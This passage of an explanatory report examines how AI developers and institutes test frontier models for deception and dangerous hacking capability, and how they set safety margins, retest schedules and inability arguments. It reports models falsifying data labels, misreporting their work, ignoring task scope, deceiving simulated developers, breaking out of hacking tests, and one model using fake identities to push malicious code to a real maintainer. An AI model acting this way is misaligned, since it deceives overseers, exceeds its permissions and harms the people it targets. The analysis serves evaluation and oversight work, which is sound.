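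Astra's requests for permission make the results harder to interpret. It often asked before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first seems less deceptive towards the user, but in these runs Astra could still deceive the simulated developers afterwards.

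### Low rates in other tests

Anyone who had seen only OpenAI's own tests would have expected Astra to behave better than Sol in AISI's simulations. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the company built a test with a similar temptation. OpenAI planted a second copy of the answer to very difficult hacking exercises in nearby infrastructure that the model wasn't supposed to attack. In another test, an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board with messages urging it to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information.

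| Test | Behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's planted answer | Attacking the forbidden infrastructure | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI's message board | Following the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Apollo's research task | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI's simulations | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did far better on three of the tests and far worse on the fourth. Each test presents a different temptation, and a model can resist one but not another. OpenAI acknowledges that a zero on its planted-answer test doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in other situations. Anyone who reports that a model doesn't deceive should therefore name the situations it was tested in.

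Apollo's result also shows that detecting a rare behaviour can take many runs. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983^100). Astra sometimes repeated the false claims when a person asked about them, or failed to correct them. Astra never falsified a label in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare.

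Apollo gave the low rates little weight. It had three days for its tests, and Astra's output showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Testers can't rely on reading a model's reasoning to tell whether the low rates can be trusted. OpenAI found in March 2026 that reasoning models had little control over the reasoning they write out, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that Astra had much more control.

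Rates of deception can also rise again from one version to the next. Astra misrepresented its work in OpenAI's coding tests a quarter as often as Sol, which looked like clear progress. Then GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deception than its predecessor in internal tests, including failing to accurately disclose what it had done, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. OpenAI dropped the planned release. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company found in November that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Developers try to preserve useful skills from one model to the next, but any round of training may change a good propensity.

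### Are the scenarios contrived?

Critics object that the researchers build deception into the tasks. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that Hagendorff's prompts describe where everything is, state what the other person knows, and set a goal that calls for deception, so the model doesn't have to infer a hidden mental state or form a deceptive aim of its own. On this view, GPT-4's success shows that it can reason about the facts it receives and choose an action that fits the goal, but not that it developed a wish to deceive.

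This objection is right about propensity, but it does little to reassure anyone worried about misuse, since a fraudster who uses a model will supply the goal too. The paper acknowledges that models have this capability and predicts that it will grow. The objection also gives a reason to discount the scores somewhat as a measure of skill, because a deceiver outside the test has to find out what the victim knows, while the test gave GPT-4 that information.

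The more serious worry about AISI's simulations is that the model recognised them as fiction and was playing along. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. OpenAI concedes in its card that if Astra attacks only when it correctly reasons that a target is simulated, the results are notably weaker evidence about its real-world behaviour. AISI was still running experiments on this when the card came out.

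Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports AISI's reply that the actions broke the test's instructions whether or not the model thought they were real. Astra sometimes noted that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. This shows that Astra failed to follow instructions, but not that it would have deceived a developer it believed was a real person.

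In late July 2026, AISI ran two hacking exercises 122 times with live internet access, and agents took unsanctioned action in ten runs. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer caught the code and refused it. AISI is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog.

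Mythos 5 might have stopped if it had known the people were real. But a model that deceives only people it believes are fictional can still deceive real people if it mistakes them for fictional ones, and testers can cause that mistake. In another set of hacking tests, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models got into the systems of three organisations.

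The maintainer's refusal is also a reason to be cautious about claims of skill at deception. Astra's deceptions succeeded against developers played by language models, which may be easier to fool than an experienced person reviewing code. Those successes therefore don't show that such an attack would usually work on a real maintainer, though a single refusal doesn't show that it can't.

The incidents don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary work, since all of them began in tests where the model was supposed to attack something. Unclear instructions may also have contributed. The prompt in AISI's July exercises listed which networks were in scope but, according to OpenAI, didn't specify how the agents were allowed to use the open internet.

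OpenAI has a more representative measurement of everyday use. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent, and had Astra and Sol each continue them from the same point. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval or getting around security controls, in 0.063% of Astra's continuations and 0.135% of Sol's. These flags cover more than deception, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, so the true rate may differ. Still, critics seem right that tests built around temptation greatly overstate how often models misbehave in normal work, though at Astra's rate a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

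## Setting safety margins, retest dates and precautions

After testing a model, a developer has to decide whether to release it, which safeguards to add and when to test again. The results describe the model on the day of the test, but these decisions usually have to hold for months. Developers therefore keep a *safety margin*, a gap between the measured capability and the capability threshold, to allow for test errors and later progress.

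### Watching for an easier skill

To get a safety margin, developers usually look for a precursor capability, an easier skill that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* finds roughly the same method in the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers work out how future models could cause harm, choose precursors, and test for them with proxy tasks, as they would for the dangerous skill itself. If a model succeeds, they stop development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place.

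For hacking, the dangerous skill might be taking over a defended company network, and the precursor might be taking over an undefended one. The developer has to estimate how far apart the two are, then test often enough to find the precursor in time.

According to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic used to repeat its tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of post-training improvements, and it kept a sixfold safety buffer. *Effective compute* counts better methods as well as more computing, so using three times as much computing three times as efficiently is a ninefold increase.

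If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate the policy uses as an example, models cross a sixfold buffer between the precursor and the dangerous skill in 9.8 months (12 × log 6 / log 9). In the worst case, the precursor appears the day after a test. A developer who tests every three months then finds it 6.8 months before the dangerous skill appears, and one who tests every six months finds it 3.8 months before. But if the gap is actually only threefold, models cross it in six months, and a developer on a six-month schedule could find both skills at once.

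### When the warning comes too late

More frequent tests can solve that problem, but they don't help if the dangerous skill arrives with the precursor or before it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* treats this as a separate way for the method to fail. AISI saw something similar on its Zero Energy range, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, succeeded in every completed run. A developer can test versions of a model saved during training, which isn't possible for an outside institute that sees only finished models.

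A late warning matters less when the danger is misuse, because the developer can still test the finished model and hold it back. A model that acts on its own could cause harm during training or internal use, before anyone has to decide whether to release it.

*Declare and Justify* asks developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. For an existing model, they assume that they have considered every relevant route to harm, that a dangerous model would have to pass the proxy tasks, and that their elicitation was adequate. For future models, they need the same three assumptions about future threats and precursors, and four more:

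| Assumption about future models | How well developers can support it |
|---|---|
| A model must have the precursor before it can have the dangerous skill | Plausible in some cases, such as basic programming before hiding a back door in complicated code, but nobody can show it rigorously |
| The gap between the two is large enough to catch the precursor | No method can predict the size of the gap, or whether there is one |
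| The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable | Feasible, if developers report honestly on methods and data as well as computing |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | Needs a track record, which did not exist in 2024 |

Hacking forecasts have since begun to build a track record, but it is poor because AISI had to revise its forecasts upward throughout 2026.

The paper proposes that developers publish these assumptions and that outside experts review the justifications. It also proposes that regulation require a halt to development where the justifications are inadequate. According to the paper, several of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so this rule would stop work on leading models now. A regulator unwilling to go that far could still require developers to publish the list, which would show the assumption a company's finding depends on most.

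### How far tests lag behind capability

Even with good precursors, tests tend to understate what a model can do. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes this mathematically, placing AI systems on a scale of danger from 0 to 10, with tests for different levels. The testers' estimate is the highest level any test detects. A system can't pass a test above its true level, but tests sometimes miss what a system can do, so the estimate is never too high and usually too low.

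If the tests have the same sensitivity *k* at every level, the chance that the estimate is more than *m* levels too low is

e^(−*km*).

The estimate is about 1/*k* levels too low on average. The safety margin has to be about 3/*k* levels for the shortfall to exceed it only 5% of the time. That is 1.5 levels if *k* is 2, but 6 levels, more than half of the scale, if *k* is 0.5.

Bova and colleagues set a danger threshold at level 5 and assumed that systems gain one level with each step of AI progress. They then varied the sensitivity of the tests:

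| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never noticing that systems have crossed the threshold | Average delay if someone notices (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| High at every level | Close to zero | 0.5 |
| A quarter as high at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| High up to level 6, then very low | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| A quarter as high up to level 6, then very low | 40% | 1.27 |

The delay in the last row looks better than the one in the second row only because it excludes the 40% of cases that are never noticed.

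Testers therefore need to keep writing harder tests even after they have some at the threshold. If those tests miss a system that has crossed it, only tests for higher levels will reveal the crossing. But with only higher-level tests, testers would discover the crossing later and have little idea how close systems were beforehand. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

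Their numbers are illustrative, and real dangers don't all fit on one scale. Their analysis also assumes tests never raise false alarms, so it can't show when extra caution does more harm than good.

### Inability arguments

Developers then have to turn the test results into a case for release. They usually make an *inability argument*, which is an argument that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version in which the developer lists dangerous capabilities as red lines and gives evidence that the system doesn't cross them.

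The hacking template by Goemans and colleagues at GovAI and AISI also lists ways each claim could fail, called *defeaters*. For example, a company under commercial pressure may pick tasks that its model does badly on. Hostile states may have better training data than the testers, and other people may keep a better scaffold secret. To allow for hidden data and scaffolds, the template recommends setting capability thresholds low enough that a model below them still wouldn't be dangerous if it did somewhat better in an attacker's hands than in the test.

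The template also calls for a plan to revise the argument when circumstances change, such as when attackers find new methods, and a plan to take the system offline quickly if the argument turns out to be wrong. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Both plans fit practice in other industries, where a safety case covers a system from the start of development until it is decommissioned, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

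The template treats each claim as true or false, but its authors suggest using probabilities in future. Doing so could change the conclusion considerably. If an argument depends on five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, it has only a 59% chance of being sound (0.9⁵). To reach 95%, the developer would need to be about 99% sure of each claim.

### A prediction that inability arguments would fail

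In Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI systems under control, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". In the same article, Lawrence Chan, then at METR, expected companies to argue instead that a model can't do dangerous things while people are watching it closely.

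In biology, the prediction came true quickly for some leading models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous capabilities. The company still made an inability argument for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

In hacking, the prediction was roughly right. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that by the last quarter of 2025, a company that tests AI systems had concluded that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. A high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it means a developer can no longer cite a low score to argue that the model lacks the capability.

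Other arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability lasted longer. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 partly because a retrained copy stayed below the company's thresholds, and METR still judged in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Even where these arguments held, companies now rely less on capability tests alone. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing sabotage risk reports for later, more capable models, rather than relying only on its assessments of capability thresholds.

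Shlegeris was therefore right about the leading models in two important areas, but not about all models or all dangers. In several cases, companies stopped using the inability argument because they could no longer rule a capability out, not because they had shown the model had it. The remaining inability arguments are also harder to support because models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise them, as Chan told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

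### Anthropic's schedule

In October 2024, Anthropic began allowing six months of post-training improvements to accumulate before a model had to be retested, up from three, because the shorter schedule had led teams to run frequent tests instead of more thorough ones. It also dropped its original sixfold buffer because it judged the science of evaluation too immature to support a precise figure. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold and informally estimate how further progress would affect its capabilities.

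These reasons are sensible, but outsiders can more easily check whether a company has kept a sixfold buffer than whether a model is "sufficiently far" from danger. Uncertainty about that distance also seems a better reason to set a larger buffer than to set no number.

The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For internal models that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, the analysis is due within 30 days of that judgement.

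A Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so by the time the next one comes out, the information could be seven months old. If hacking horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they grow about 2.8-fold in seven months. The separate analyses should reduce this problem, but only if Anthropic recognises that a new model is significantly more capable.

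### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

OpenAI sometimes takes precautions before it has proof that a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, it said of its upcoming model Astra, "we cannot rule out the critical capability level". In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the precautions, which included isolated test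 environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection of the model's parameters. OpenAI also paused any work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. If it had waited for that result before strengthening security, it would have worked with a Critical model for more than three weeks under weaker protections. When precautions have to begin during development, it makes sense to require them once a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, which takes much less evidence than confirming that it has.

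The thresholds may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. Anyone comparing an old rating with a new one should check that "High" and "Critical" still mean the same thing.

OpenAI has since added earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. By November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These reviews can catch a danger that a test just before release would find too late.

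In December, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would be based on *perplexity*, combined with other tests. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, measures how well a model predicts text. A loss of 0.69 nats gives a perplexity of 2, equivalent to the uncertainty between two equally likely tokens.

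OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Average loss is also a poor measure of any one skill, so perplexity seems better for deciding when to retest a model than for showing that it lacks a dangerous capability.

### The European code

The European Commission published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for weak elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and the chance that attackers will get around the safeguards. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

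Signatories also define levels of risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest level their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they have to explain their assumptions. For their most capable models, they generally update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. Even wrong forecasts are useful, because regulators can compare them with what happened and ask for a larger margin next time.

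### Do company reports show why a model is safe?

Critics say companies often publish test scores without explaining why those scores imply safety. In 2025, OpenAI rated its o3 model below High in biology, although o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests in its report. OpenAI did not explain how the scores led to that rating, or what result would have led to a High rating. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of chemical, biological and similar weapons, but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't say what the thresholds meant.

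The scoring method can also hide how close a model is to a threshold. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, counting one attempt per task. When it allowed several attempts, the score was about 0.72. Readers can't tell how large the margin is unless they know which score the company compares with its threshold.

Anthropic argues that no fixed set of tests can determine whether a model has a dangerous capability, because predefined tests may miss new risks or raise alarms well below the level that matters, and its most accurate tests change often. It therefore prefers to weigh all the evidence together. It leaves some details out of public reports to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers.

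That explains why a company might not commit itself to one test in advance, but not why it can't say afterwards which results persuaded it. Anthropic's newer Risk Reports partly answer the criticism, because they have to include the company's reasoning about each threat. However, the policy requires an outside review in only two cases. One is when a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, requests a review, and that review may stay private.

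OpenAI has responded by giving outsiders more access. In November 2026, it announced agreements to show Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire some of its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. The assignments described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mainly concern alignment and monitoring. They may reveal much about how OpenAI's models behave, but less about whether OpenAI is justified in concluding that a model lacks dangerous biology or hacking capabilities.

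### The cost of false alarms

Precautions against a capability that a model doesn't have can also be expensive. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of self-replication skill. A year later, the company decided that this level didn't require them and made it a "checkpoint" that leads to more tests.

OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that its new requirements slow releases. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a real drawback of acting alone, but the argument also suits a company that wants to keep releasing models, and Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen.

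Developers can limit disruption by starting with the least disruptive precautions. Suppose a dangerous release would do 1,000 units of harm, a two-month delay would do 50, and isolating the test machines would do 1. If either precaution would fully prevent the harm from release, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 5%, and the isolation when it is above 0.1%. At a 1% chance, the developer should isolate the machines and keep testing, but needn't delay the release yet. OpenAI did something similar in August when it tightened security before settling Astra's rating.

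### Rewriting "the model cannot do it"

Suppose a developer wants to report that its model cannot take over a company network. Its testers build six simulated networks, each of which would take an expert about 40 hours to attack. They give the model ten attempts at each, and all 60 fail. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 4.9%. With a correlation of 0.1 between attempts on the same network, the limit is 9%. With that same correlation, 60 failed attempts on only three networks would give a limit of 13%.

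The company considers a success rate of 10% dangerous, because attackers can try repeatedly. It also spends $200,000 fine-tuning a copy of the model on 1,000 solved exercises, since it expects anyone who stole the parameters to spend no more than that. The fine-tuned copy also fails all 60 attempts. The same training unlocked a password-locked model, so it would probably have brought out a hidden skill in this model too.

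To find the margin, the testers use shorter tasks, on which the fine-tuned copy has a 50% time horizon of one hour. On the time-horizon curve with β equal to 1, a model would complete 10% of 40-hour attacks once its 50% horizon reached about 4.4 hours, so the margin is a factor of 4.4. If horizons double every four months, later models will use it up in 8.6 months. The company halves this to about four months because hacking forecasts have tended to be too slow, and reserves one of those months for adding safeguards. The report can then read:

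> On December 1, 2026, version 3.1 of the model failed all 60 attempts to take over six simulated company networks. Testers used a version that does not refuse, up to 100 million tokens per attempt and the better of two scaffolds. The 95% upper limit on its success rate on these networks is 9%. A copy fine-tuned for $200,000 also failed all 60 attempts. That copy's 50% time horizon for hacking is one hour, and we expect danger at a horizon of 4.4 hours. This finding expires on March 1, 2027, or sooner if anyone trains the model further, a new scaffold or larger token budget raises the horizon to two hours, the model's parameters leak, or we find a fault in the test or signs that the model held back. It does not cover later models.

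The two-hour horizon works as a precursor. When a model reaches it, nearly half of the margin, measured in doublings, is gone, and the dangerous level is about 4.6 months away at the same rate of progress.

The statement also shows that the company only narrowly ruled out a 10% success rate. If one of the 60 attempts had succeeded, the upper limit would have risen to about 14%. A company uncomfortable with such a narrow margin can run more attempts, preferably on more networks.

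With this finding, the company could reasonably offer the model through its own website until March without extra safeguards against this kind of attack. It shouldn't publish the parameters on the same basis, because it couldn't withdraw them when the finding expires. If March 1 passes without a new test, the company should no longer rule out the capability and should take extra precautions until it has new results.
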